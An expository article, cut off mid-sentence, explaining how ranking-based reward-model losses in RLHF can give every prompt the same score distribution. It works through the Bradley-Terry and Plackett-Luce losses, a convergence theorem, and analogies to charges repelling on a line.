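# Reward collapse: why ranking losses can give every prompt the same reward distribution

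## Reward models trained on rankings, and the claim about them

Reward models are neural networks that score a language model's answers, and a later stage of training adjusts the language model to raise those scores. Many reward models learn from rankings. People put several answers to the same prompt in order, and training moves the reward model towards scoring each answer above the ones ranked below it. Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) argued in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* that this training, carried far enough, gives the answers to every prompt the same set of scores, an effect called reward collapse. A request for a story, whose answers range from poor to excellent, would end up with the same spread of scores as a question with one right answer.

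### From preferences to a score

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard three-stage recipe to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022. A pretrained language model only continues text, so developers first fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then train a reward model on human preferences between completions (responses to a prompt). Finally, the language model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring completions more likely.

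Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how this went for InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and collected rankings for some 33,000 training prompts. Their reward model was a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the core of what the language model maximises for a prompt $x$ and completion $y$ is

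$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$ is the model from the first stage, and $\beta$ (0.02 in their runs) sets the price of drifting away from it. The score enters this formula at its full size. A completion that scores 3 pulls harder against the penalty than one that scores 1, so the gaps between scores matter here as well as the order.

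The labellers' rankings contain only the order of the completions. One reason to collect rankings instead of scores is that people use rating scales differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, identical content received ratings across the whole scale. The paper lists differences in scale calibration among the likely distortions, along with the possibility that raters had no real preference. A ranking avoids the calibration problem because each labeller compares completions only with one another. Rankings also have other advantages. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a 2000 study by McCarty and Shrum in which forced-choice rankings separated people's preferences more finely than rating scales did and produced fewer extreme scores.

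Ouyang and colleagues used rankings for a more practical reason, to collect comparisons faster. A labeller who ranks $n$ completions provides $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons at once. They showed labellers four to nine completions per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

A ranking omits how much better one response is than another. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), separate groups of annotators rated and ranked the same responses. In one example, the raters gave very different scores to two short responses, one correct and the other wrong. A ranking of that pair records one win, just as it would for two stories of almost equal merit. InstructGPT's labellers scored each completion from 1 to 7 and then ranked the set, in an interface that encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. The reward model's training objective did not use the scores, and Ouyang and colleagues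 dropped the ties.

### The ranking loss

For every remaining pair, write $y_w$ for the preferred completion and $y_l$ for the rejected one. With $n$ completions per prompt (the original has $K$), the InstructGPT loss is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{n}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is the reward model's parameters, $D$ is the dataset of comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. As Lambert shows, the formula follows from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of contests in which an item with score $r_i$ beats an item with score $r_j$ with probability $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Two completions with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, while a completion that leads by 2 should win about 88% of the time.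 Minimising the loss makes the observed preferences as probable as possible.

The loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it, which is why Ouyang and colleagues shifted their finished reward model so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that one completion beats another, say 88%, but a single ranking shows only which one won. Widening the gap in the winner's favour therefore always lowers that pair's share of the loss, whether the labeller found the choice obvious or nearly arbitrary.

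Song and colleagues put the objective in a more general form. They write $R(\text{prom}, \text{compl})$ for the score and replace the log-sigmoid with any increasing function $U$, the utility function. Training then maximises

$$\sum_{\text{prompts}} \;\sum_{\text{pairs } (w,l)} U\big(R_\theta(\text{prom}, \text{compl}_w) - R_\theta(\text{prom}, \text{compl}_l)\big).$$

A prompt whose $n$ responses have scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, ordered from best-ranked to worst-ranked, contributes $\sum_{i<j} U(r_i - r_j)$, a sum of $n(n-1)/2$ terms. The InstructGPT loss uses $U(z) = \log \sigma(z)$ and multiplies the sum by a negative constant. Song and colleagues keep all scores between 0 and 1, so they use $\log \sigma(cz)$, where the constant $c$ (4 in their experiments) stretches the differences to a useful range.

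### Two prompts and the scores they should get

A prompt's reward distribution is the distribution of scores that its $n$ completions receive. Song and colleagues use two prompts to illustrate the distributions they want. "Write a short story about your best friend" is open-ended. It has many acceptable answers of graded quality, so they think its completions should receive a continuous range of rewards. "What is the capital of New Zealand" is closed-ended. Only Wellington is correct, so its completions should score either high or low, with little in between. A distribution with nearly all scores close to 0 or 1 is called polarised.

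One reward model normally has to serve both kinds of prompt. By Ouyang and colleagues' count, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of their prompts, and classification and question answering about 18%. Their sample prompts include a story about a bear who goes to the beach and a question about the capital of California. (They file the latter under "open QA", which is their category label and does not make it open-ended in the sense used here.)

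Whether the two prompts should have these particular distributions depends on what a score ought to mean, which is open to dispute. A strictly two-valued distribution is an idealisation, because a labeller may well prefer a full sentence with some context to a bare "Wellington", or the reverse, even though both are correct. But reward collapse is a problem as long as the two prompts should have different distributions, and that is much harder to dispute.

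### The claim and its history

According to Song and colleagues, the reward distribution becomes identical across prompts in the terminal phase of training. By then the model fits the training rankings almost as well as the objective allows, a state they call the interpolating regime. They argue that this happens because the objective contains nothing about a prompt except the order of its completions.

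Suppose each prompt has four completions, scores lie between 0 and 1, and $U(z) = \log \sigma(4z)$. The sum over the six pairs is largest when the scores are about 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. If a labeller ranks four answers to the New Zealand question in strict order (a helpful sentence naming Wellington, the bare word "Wellington", "Auckland", and "Sydney"), the reward model that best fits this ranking gives "Wellington" 0.70 and "Auckland" 0.30. The gap between the two right answers (0.30) is not much smaller than the gap between "Wellington" and "Auckland" (0.40). Four stories about a best friend, ranked the same way, would get the same four scores.

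Song and colleagues posted the first version as a preprint on 28 May 2023. That year they also presented the work as a poster at "The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning", a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The poster's longer title added *A Prompt-Aware Approach to Preference Rankings*, which refers to their proposed remedy, a utility function that varies with the prompt. They also suspected that the effect might be related to GPT-4's poorer calibration after RLHF. They posted a revised preprint on 29 October 2025, with a formal theorem for the central claim and a new experiment on GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters.

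The claim concerns the "terminal phase" of training, a limit that many developers deliberately stop short of. Lambert describes a single pass over the comparison data as the most common practice. Ouyang and colleagues made only one pass because further passes quickly overfitted the reward model. Even a single pass caused overfitting when they shuffled all the pairs together, since each completion could then drive up to $n-1$ separate updates. They fixed this by putting all of a prompt's pairs into one batch element. How closely a reward model approaches the limit in one pass is an empirical question.

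### Other things called collapse

A reward model with collapsed distributions still uses the prompt to decide which completion is better. For example, "Wellington" should rank first when the prompt asks for the capital of New Zealand, and far lower when it asks for the capital of Australia. But the set of scores assigned to the ranked completions is the same for every prompt. Pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which a reward model agrees with the labeller, therefore cannot reveal the collapse, because a fully collapsed model could still order every pair correctly.

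Reward collapse occurs in the model that scores responses. It is distinct from the loss of variety in a language model's own text, usually called mode collapse, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses mode collapse after RLHF and traces it to maximising expected return over finished outputs. On that account, variety can disappear even when the reward is well specified.

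Several papers from 2026 use "reward collapse" in a second sense, for a breakdown during reinforcement learning, after the reward function is already in place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of completions for each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward lies from the group's average. When they added a penalty tied to the length of wrong answers, the language model drifted towards outputs too short to reason in. With the penalty's weight at only 0.01, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 88.8% to 65.8% over 1,200 training steps, and the average output shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the term for a training run that failed after its developers split long interactions into many samples with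 a shared opening. It relates the failure to an earlier finding in which the variance of the rewards collapses and the language model degenerates.

In that last description, the rewards bunch together until the algorithm has little left to learn from. Song and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, where the scores for each prompt stay well apart but are spread the same way for every prompt. Some writers on reinforcement learning use more specific names for the bunching. *What Broke & Why* (2026), for example, uses the terms "advantage collapse" and "entropy collapse" for a run in which almost every attempt at a coding task earned zero reward and the model was soon producing outputs of about four tokens.

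## Why one set of scores is best for every prompt

Most of the argument for reward collapse concerns a single prompt. Call its contribution to the training objective $S$, with the scores listed from best-ranked to worst-ranked and all of them between 0 and 1:

$$S(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\sum_{i<j}U(r_i-r_j)$$

Song and colleagues base their argument on this function, whose only inputs are $n$ scores. If a story prompt and a question about New Zealand have the same number of ranked completions, they also have the same $S$, so the scores that maximise $S$ for one also maximise it for the other.

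### The best scores for a single prompt

Some features of the best scores are the same for any increasing $U$. The top-ranked completion's score is always the first number in a difference, so raising it raises every term that contains it. Its best value is therefore the maximum, 1. The bottom-ranked completion's score is always subtracted, so its best value is the minimum, 0.

Song and colleagues prove that the best scores also follow the ranking. If a model gave a lower-ranked completion a higher score than one ranked above it, swapping the two scores would increase the total. The swap would raise the term for that pair and the terms that compare either completion with any ranked between them, and it would leave the sum of the remaining terms unchanged.

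The smallest cases need only a few lines of algebra. (These calculations, and the numerical examples later in the section, are the author's own.) With two completions per prompt ($n=2$), there is one term, $U(r_1-r_2)$. For any increasing $U$, this term is largest when the difference is as wide as the interval allows, so the scores are 1 and 0. Reward collapse is then complete and rather trivial, because every preferred completion scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, whether the choice is between a brilliant story and a slightly less brilliant one or between "Wellington" and "Sydney".

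With $n=3$ the outer scores are again 1 and 0, and only the middle score $r$ is left to settle:

$$S(1,r,0)=U(1-r)+U(r)+U(1).$$

Raising $r$ widens the middle completion's lead over the last one and narrows the top completion's lead over the middle one. If $U$ is strictly concave, meaning that each further step in a difference adds less to $U$ than the step before, widening the smaller gap adds more to the sum $U(1-r)+U(r)$ than narrowing the larger one subtracts. The sum is therefore largest when the gaps are equal: $U(1-r)+U(r)\le 2U(1/2)$, with equality only when $r=1/2$. So every strictly concave increasing utility function produces the scores 1, 1/2 and 0.

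When $U$ is strictly concave, $S$ has exactly one maximiser on the interval for any $n$, so the best scores are the same for every prompt. If $U$ were strictly convex instead, so that each further step added more than the last, the sum $U(1-r)+U(r)$ would be largest at both $r=0$ and $r=1$. The scores 1, 1, 0 and the scores 1, 0, 0 would then be equally good, and different prompts could end up with different ones.

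The choice of $U$ affects the scores only from $n=4$ onwards. When $n=4$, the two middle scores are, by symmetry, $1-t$ and $t$ for some $t$, and where the maximum lies inside the interval, $t$ satisfies $U'(t)=U'(1-t)+U'(1-2t)$. The solution depends on $U$, and the log-sigmoid with $c=4$ gives the middle scores of 0.70 and 0.30 in the earlier example. Assigning different strictly concave utility functions to different prompts therefore can't give those prompts different scores when $n$ is 2 or 3.

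### From one prompt to all of them

Suppose there are $N$ prompts, each with $n$ ranked completions. Let $r^*$ be the scores that maximise $S$, and let $S^*$ be the maximum value. No prompt can contribute more than $S^*$, so the total can't exceed $N S^*$, and it equals $N S^*$ only if every prompt contributes exactly $S^*$. Only the scores $r^*$ achieve $S^*$, so a model that reaches a total of $N S^*$ must give those same scores to the completions of every prompt.

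Training a separate reward model on each prompt would give the same set of scores, because the optimization problem is the same for every prompt. The shared scores are therefore not a compromise between different optima for story prompts and factual questions. Adding more prompts of either kind, or rebalancing the mix, doesn't move the optimum.

That argument assumes that every prompt has the same number of completions, $n$. InstructGPT's rankings varied in length, and the best scores for a nine-way ranking differ from those for a four-way one. For such a dataset, the argument predicts one set of scores for each value of $n$, so story prompts and factual questions with the same $n$ still share a set. The InstructGPT loss also divides each prompt's sum by the number of pairs, but multiplying $S$ by a positive constant doesn't change which scores maximize it. The argument also assumes that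 the ranking is strict and that the loss includes every pair. Dropping a tied pair removes a term from $S$, which can change the best scores.

The argument depends most on the assumption that the model is flexible enough to give each completion whatever score $S$ requires without changing the scores of the others. For example, suppose a linear model's score is $\langle\theta,\phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and completion, and $\theta$ is a list of $d$ weights that training adjusts. If the $Nn$ feature lists are linearly independent, which requires $d \ge Nn$, then the model can produce any set of scores with a suitable $\theta$, including $r^*$ on every prompt. With far fewer features than completions, this is no longer guaranteed.

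Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse linear reward models of this kind, whose features usually come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They hold $\phi$ fixed in their theory but note that InstructGPT's training could keep adjusting it. A reward model that adjusts all its layers can fit many more reward functions than a linear one with the same last layer, though a given training run may not reach the ceiling even if the model can.

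Their main result might seem to contradict reward collapse. Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood, the method behind the ranking loss, recovers the true reward function. With $N$ comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}},$$

so it shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. If stories and factual questions truly have different spreads of reward, the estimated model should end up with different spreads too.

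The two results apply to opposite situations. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, the true reward is a linear function of $d$ features, and $d$ stays fixed while $N$ grows. The model has to fit more and more comparisons with the same few weights, so it can't give each prompt the scores that would optimize $S$ alone. It has to find weights that do well on average, and if labellers' choices vary in the way the Bradley-Terry model assumes, those weights carry information about the size of the gaps. In the setting of Song and colleagues, the model has enough freedom to treat every prompt as a separate problem, and a single ranking contains no information about gaps. Reward collapse is then an unusual form of overfitting, since the model can get every comparison in the training data right and still have the wrong distances between scores.

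### How close to the maximum is close enough

Training never reaches the maximum exactly, so an argument about the exact maximiser is not enough. Scores that nearly maximise $S$ could still be far from $r^*$ if $S$ were very flat near its peak. Theorem 1 in the 2025 version of the paper by Song and colleagues addresses this possibility.

The theorem needs a stronger form of concavity. A utility function is $\mu$-strongly concave, for some positive number $\mu$, if for all differences $a$ and $b$

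$$U(b)\le U(a)+U'(a)(b-a)-\frac{\mu}{2}(b-a)^2.$$

The first two terms on the right give the tangent line to $U$ at $a$. A concave function lies on or below its tangent lines, and a strongly concave one lies below each of them by at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance from the point of tangency.

Call the difference between $N S^*$ and the total that the model actually reaches the shortfall. Theorem 1 states that if $U$ is $\mu$-strongly concave and the shortfall is at most $\mu n\varepsilon^2/2$, then every prompt $x$ has a number $c(x)$ such that

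$$\big|R(x,y_i)-r^*_i-c(x)\big|\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for } i=1,\dots,n,$$

where $y_i$ is the completion ranked $i$-th. In words, each prompt's scores lie within $\varepsilon$ of the shared scores once one has slid the whole set up or down by $c(x)$.

The proof first bounds each prompt's shortfall. No prompt can contribute more than $S^*$, so every shortfall is zero or positive. The shortfalls add up to the total, so each is also at most $\mu n\varepsilon^2/2$.

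What remains is to turn a small shortfall into a small distance. Let $v_i=r_i-r^*_i$ be the amount by which a prompt's $i$-th score misses its ideal value. Apply the strong-concavity inequality to each pair of completions and add up the results:

$$S(r)\le S(r^*)+\sum_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial r_i}(r^*)\,v_i-\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i<j}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

The middle sum is the slope of $S$ at its best point in the direction of $v$. It can't be positive, because otherwise a small step in that direction would improve on the best point while keeping all scores between 0 and 1. Dropping it leaves the inequality true. The last sum has a simpler form. If $\bar v$ is the average of the $v_i$, then

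$$\sum_{i<j}(v_i-v_j)^2=n\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2,$$

and so

$$S^*-S(r)\ge\frac{\mu n}{2}\sum_i(v_i-\bar v)^2.$$

If the left-hand side is at most $\mu n\varepsilon^2/2$, the squared deviations add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$, so no single deviation exceeds $\varepsilon$. Setting $c(x)=\bar v$ gives the theorem. The factor $n$ appears because moving one completion's score changes its difference from all $n-1$ others, so longer rankings constrain each score more tightly.

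The theorem has to allow for a shift because $S$ depends only on differences. On the unit interval, though, there is almost no room to shift. The best scores already run all the way from 0 to 1. The top completion can't score above 1, so $v_1\le 0$, and since $v_1$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $c(x)$, the shift is at most $\varepsilon$. The bottom completion can't score below 0, so $v_n\ge 0$, and the shift is at least $-\varepsilon$. Each score therefore lies within $2\varepsilon$ of its shared value with no shift at all. (The true bound is $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, since a shift away from zero uses up some of the $\varepsilon^2$ that the squared deviations have to share.)

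For example, suppose $n=3$ and $U$ is the log-sigmoid utility with $c=4$, for which $\mu$ is about 0.28. If a prompt gets the scores 1, 0.6 and 0 instead of the best scores, 1, 0.5 and 0, the theorem's inequality implies that $S$ falls by at least 0.0028. It actually falls by 0.0169, about six times as much. The bound is lower because $\mu$ has to hold even where $U$ curves least, and $S$ curves more sharply than that near the best scores.

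Taken literally, the theorem's condition is so strict that a real training run on a large dataset is unlikely to meet it. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $n=3$, the total shortfall allowed across all prompts is about 0.0042. InstructGPT's reward-model dataset has 33,000 prompts, so the average shortfall allowed per prompt would be about one ten-millionth.

But the proof also limits how far scores can deviate on average. If the shortfall averages 0.0042 per prompt, then the sum of a prompt's squared deviations averages at most $0.1^2$. At most a quarter of the prompts can then have a score more than 0.2 from its shared value after the shift, since each such prompt has a sum above $0.2^2$, which is four times that bound. A model with this average fit would show reward collapse on most prompts but could have different score distributions on the rest. The theorem covers every prompt only because its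 condition is very strict, so a low average loss alone doesn't guarantee collapse on every prompt.

### Which utility functions qualify

The log-sigmoid satisfies the theorem's condition as long as the scores stay in a bounded interval. For $U(z)=\log\sigma(cz)$ the second derivative is

$$U''(z)=-c^2\,\sigma(cz)\big(1-\sigma(cz)\big).$$

This is negative everywhere and gets closer to zero as $z$ moves away from zero. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the difference $z$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and the value closest to zero occurs at $z=\pm1$. The constant is therefore $\mu=c^2\sigma(c)(1-\sigma(c))$, which is about 0.28 for $c=4$ and 0.20 for $c=1$.

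Larger values of $c$ eventually weaken the guarantee. At $c=10$ the constant is only about 0.0045, because a difference near 1 puts the sigmoid so close to its limit that widening the gap brings almost no gain. The best scores are still unique, but a model's scores can be further from them before the theorem guarantees a noticeably worse objective. If scores are unbounded, no positive $\mu$ works for the log-sigmoid, and the objective has no maximum.

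The linear utility $U(z)=z$ fails the condition on any interval, since a straight line never falls away from its tangent. What goes wrong is easiest to see with three completions. The sum is then

$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_1-r_3)+(r_2-r_3)=2r_1-2r_3,$$

and the middle score has cancelled out. Whatever the middle completion gains on the one below, it loses against the one above. A story prompt could have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 while the New Zealand question had 1, 0.95 and 0, and both would be at the maximum. Being at the maximum would then leave the two prompts free to have different reward distributions.

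This freedom is small. For $n$ completions, the linear utility multiplies the score of the $i$-th completion by $n+1-2i$, which is positive for the upper half of the ranking, negative for the lower half, and zero only for the middle completion when $n$ is odd. When $n$ is even, the best scores are therefore unique, and every prompt gets 1 for the upper half and 0 for the lower half. So strong concavity is sufficient to force a common distribution, but not necessary. In most cases, the linear utility changes the distribution that the prompts share but doesn't prevent reward collapse.

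### Losses that use the whole ranking at once

The sum over pairs simplified the algebra, but the central step works for any loss that depends only on a prompt's scores, sorted by rank. If a unique set of scores on the interval is best under such a loss, it is best for every prompt with the same $n$, and a flexible enough model that reaches the optimum must assign it to all of them.

The main alternative to the pairwise loss is a listwise loss based on the Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks a favourite from all $n$ completions, with a probability for each completion proportional to the exponential of its score. Then the labeller picks a favourite from those that remain, and so on down to the last. The probability of the observed ranking is

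$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{n}e^{r_j}},$$

and training maximises its logarithm. With two completions the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this loss served in training the early RLHF models Starling 7B and 34B.

Zhu and colleagues compare the listwise method with InstructGPT's practice of splitting a ranking into pairs. Both methods converge on the true reward under their assumptions, but the listwise one has less variance in the limit of large samples, so it uses the information in a ranking more efficiently. It has no extra information, though, since both methods start from the same ordering. Like $S$, its formula contains the $n$ scores in ranked order and nothing about the prompt. The formula's logarithm is also strictly concave, except along a common shift of all scores, so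 it again has exactly one maximiser on the unit interval.

The three-completion case shows that this maximiser can differ from the pairwise one. The outer scores are 1 and 0 as before. Setting the derivative with respect to the middle score to zero gives $e^{2r}=e+1$, so

$$r=\tfrac12\log(e+1)\approx0.66.$$

Under the pairwise loss, the middle score was 0.5 for every strictly concave $U$. The listwise loss puts it closer to the top, but it falls to about 0.50 when the scores are multiplied by 4 inside the exponentials. In every case, all prompts get the same middle score, so a listwise loss changes the shape of the reward distribution but still gives every prompt the same one.

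Adding the same constant to every score leaves the Plackett-Luce likelihood unchanged, as *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) notes. This constant is the counterpart of $c(x)$. *LexLattice* (2026), which describes a system that summarises documents by choosing paragraphs from them, uses the same loss and concludes that it fixes only the relative order of the scores. That is slightly too strong, because the likelihood also depends on the gaps between scores, which a shift preserves. This is why the middle score above came out at 0.66 rather than anywhere between 0 and 1.

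*LexLattice* anchors the level of the scores by adding a second term, with a weight of 0.3, that classifies each paragraph as belonging in the summary or not. This doesn't prevent reward collapse between two documents with the same number of paragraphs and the same number of selected ones. The extra term, like the ranking loss, is identical for both documents, so the same scores are still best for both. When the number of selected items varies, the term adds information that a ranking leaves out, such as the fact that two of the four answers to the New Zealand question are correct.

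Bounded scores and a listwise loss aren't enough for the argument either. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which concerns learning from recorded behaviour rather than language, tests a Plackett-Luce loss on a reward model whose scores lie between 0 and a fixed maximum. Each training step uses ten segments of behaviour drawn from a ranked list. Because the groups are drawn from the same list, a segment can rank third in one group and eighth in another. It has only one score, so the groups can't all have the same ten scores, however flexible the model.

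Rankings of completions to separate prompts normally lack such overlaps, so each prompt can reach its own maximum independently. This separation depends on how people choose to collect the data. Zhu and colleagues remark that comparisons can also be made across prompts, and that their results extend easily to that case. A labeller who compared a story with an answer about New Zealand would link the two prompts' scores. The total would then no longer split into separate copies of $S$, and the derivation above would not apply.

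## The shape of the shared distribution

The shared scores depend on the utility function $U$, mainly through its slope $U'(z)$, the rate at which utility rises as a score difference $z$ widens. If $U$ is much steeper at small differences than at large ones, keeping neighbouring scores apart adds enough utility that the best scores spread out along the interval. If the slope is nearly the same everywhere, the best scores form two tight groups at opposite ends, because one wide gap between the groups increases the difference for many pairs at once.

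### Four completions

With four completions, the smallest number at which the choice of $U$ matters, the best scores are $1$, $1-a$, $a$ and $0$. At $a=0$ the scores are fully polarised, and at $a=1/3$ they are evenly spaced. Between those extremes, $a$ satisfies the condition already given,

$$U'(a)=U'(1-a)+U'(1-2a),$$

which describes a balance for the second-ranked completion. Lowering its score widens the gap below the top completion, which is worth $U'(a)$. Raising it widens the gaps above the two completions beneath it, which is worth the right-hand side. If raising it is worth at least as much even when $a=0$, that is, if $U'(0)\le 2U'(1)$, the second score rises all the way to 1 and the third falls to 0.

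The values in this table are the author's own calculations.

| Utility function | $a$ | Best scores |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| $\log\sigma(z)$ | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| $z^{0.8}$ | 0.030 | 1, 0.97, 0.03, 0 |
| $z^{0.2}$ | 0.252 | 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| $\log z$ | 0.276 | 1, 0.72, 0.28, 0 |
| $\log\sigma(4z)$ | 0.303 | 1, 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| $-1/z$ | 0.319 | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |

In the earlier ranking of answers about New Zealand's capital, $U(z)=z^{0.8}$ gives the second-ranked "Wellington" a reward of 0.97 and the third-ranked "Auckland" 0.03. These rewards roughly suit a closed-ended prompt, but four stories about a best friend would also get 1, 0.97, 0.03 and 0. Using $U(z)=-1/z$ spreads the stories' rewards sensibly but gives the wrong answer "Auckland" 0.32.

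The two log-sigmoid rows differ only in the constant $c$ that multiplies the score differences. For $\log\sigma(cz)$, the condition $U'(0)\le 2U'(1)$ becomes $e^c\le 3$, so the four scores are fully polarised whenever $c$ is below about 1.10. The ordinary log-sigmoid has $c=1$, so when scores are confined to the unit interval, it gives the same four scores as the linear utility.

### Many completions

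Song and colleagues sort their utility functions into three classes. The first is $z^\gamma$ with $0<\gamma<1$. The second is $-z^{-\gamma}$ with $0<\gamma\le 1$, together with $\log z$, which they count as the case $\gamma=0$. The third is the log-sigmoid with different amounts of stretching. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the second class as $-z^{\gamma}$, which would decrease as the gap widened. The 2023 version has the right exponent.)

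For the first two classes, the best scores approach a Beta distribution as the number of completions grows. A symmetric Beta distribution, $\text{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$, has a density on the interval from 0 to 1 proportional to

$$\big[x(1-x)\big]^{\alpha-1}.$$

When $\alpha$ is below 1 the density is lowest in the middle and climbs steeply towards both ends, and the smaller $\alpha$ is, the more of the distribution lies near 0 and 1. At $\alpha=1$ the density is flat. The limits are

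$$z^\gamma:\ \text{Beta}\Big(\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2},\tfrac{1-\gamma}{2}\Big),\qquad \log z:\ \text{Beta}\big(\tfrac12,\tfrac12\big),\qquad -z^{-\gamma}:\ \text{Beta}\Big(\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2},\tfrac{1+\gamma}{2}\Big).$$

So a larger $\gamma$ pushes scores towards the two ends of the range in the first class and spreads them more evenly in the second. The last column below gives the share of scores in the limit that lie within 0.1 of either end, also calculated by the author.

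| Utility function | Limit for many completions | Share within 0.1 of an end |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ | half at 0, half at 1 | 100% |
| $z^{0.8}$ | Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 81% |
| $z^{0.2}$ | Beta(0.4, 0.4) | 48% |
| $\log z$ | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 41% |
| $-1/z$ | uniform | 20% |

The range stops at the uniform distribution. None of these functions produces a bell-shaped distribution, in which most completions are middling and a few are excellent or terrible. Yet the quality of many answers sampled from one language model could plausibly follow such a distribution.

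The limiting distributions for infinitely many completions approximate the scores fairly well even for four. If the four scores sat at evenly spaced quantiles of the limiting distribution, $a$ would be 0.25 for $\log z$ and 0.33 for $-1/z$, compared with true values of 0.28 and 0.32. The approximation is worse for $z^{0.8}$, giving 0.015 when the true value is 0.030, though the scores are almost completely polarised in both cases.

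### Charges on a line

With $U(z)=-1/z$, finding the best scores is an old problem in physics. The electrostatic energy of two equal charges is inversely proportional to the distance between them, so maximising $S$ is the same as finding the positions on a line segment at which $n$ equal charges have the least energy. J. J. Thomson proposed charges on a sphere as a model of the atom, and the original Thomson problem is to find their least-energy positions. In *Thomson problem in one dimension*, Amore and Jacobo (2018) study charges on curves and trace the case of a straight needle to James Clerk Maxwell.

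Other utility functions correspond to other laws of repulsion, where $U'(z)$ is the force between two scores a distance $z$ apart. The equation for $a$ in the four-completion case is then the condition that the forces on the second charge cancel. The ranking only determines which completion takes which position.

Charges on a needle crowd slightly towards the ends, because each charge near an end has almost all the others pushing it outwards. With four charges, the middle gap is about 13% wider than the outer ones. Amore and Jacobo computed the arrangements for up to 200 charges, and then for 500, 1,000 and 2,000. The variation in the gaps fell steadily as they added charges and appeared to be approaching zero, but even with 2,000 charges the middle of the needle was still sparser than the ends. Song and colleagues cite this work among their proofs of the uniform limit, but for the needle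 it offers only numerical evidence. Because the convergence is slow, the "uniform" distribution of four or nine completions is only roughly uniform.

*On the distribution of charges in a conducting needle* (2025) models charges as beads on the interval from 0 to 1, the same interval as the scores here. It starts from separate beads because individual charges create the field, while the continuous density is a convenient approximation. The Beta curve is likewise an approximation for reward models, since a labeller ranks only a handful of completions and the curve describes how their scores would be distributed if there were many more.

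Mathematicians had already derived the other limits in the second class by studying points that repel each other. For an energy of $1/r^s$ with $0<s<1$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, *Riesz s-equilibrium measures on d-rectifiable sets as s approaches d* (Calef and Hardin, 2008) gives the limiting density as a constant times $(1-x^2)^{(s-1)/2}$. Rescaling the interval to run from 0 to 1 gives the Beta distribution above with $\gamma=s$. As $s$ rises to 1, the exponent goes to zero and the density becomes flat.

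The logarithmic case has an exact answer for every $n$. *The impact of Stieltjes' work on continued fractions and orthogonal polynomials* describes an electrostatic problem on an interval in which the charges settle at the zeros of Jacobi polynomials, a classical family of polynomials. With four charges, two of them at the ends of the interval from $-1$ to 1, the relevant polynomial is proportional to $5x^2-1$. Its zeros are at $\pm1/\sqrt5$, which on the unit interval gives

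$$a=\frac{5-\sqrt5}{10}\approx 0.276,$$

as in the table. For many charges the zeros follow the arcsine distribution, another name for $\text{Beta}(1/2,1/2)$.

All the power-law cases belong to a single family. In *On the solution of a Riesz equilibrium problem and integral identities*, Chafaï, Saff and Womersley (2021) restate a theorem by Marcel Riesz about repelling charge in a ball of dimension two or more, and mention that George Pólya and Gábor Szegő had already treated the one-dimensional case. The theorem's formula covers energies of $1/r^s$ for positive $s$, $-\log r$ for $s=0$ and $-r^{-s}$ for negative $s$. Setting the dimension to one gives $\text{Beta}\big(\frac{1+s}{2},\frac{1+s}{2}\big)$ for every $s$ between $-1$ and 1, which reproduces the distributions for the first two classes of utility function. At $s=-1$, where the utility is linear, all the charge moves to the two endpoints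 of the interval, so half the scores are 0 and half are 1.

### The limit as a maximum

For utility functions outside the power-law family, Song and colleagues characterise the limit as the solution of a maximisation problem. Dividing $S$ by the number of pairs gives the average of $U$ over all pairs of scores. As $n$ grows, this average approaches

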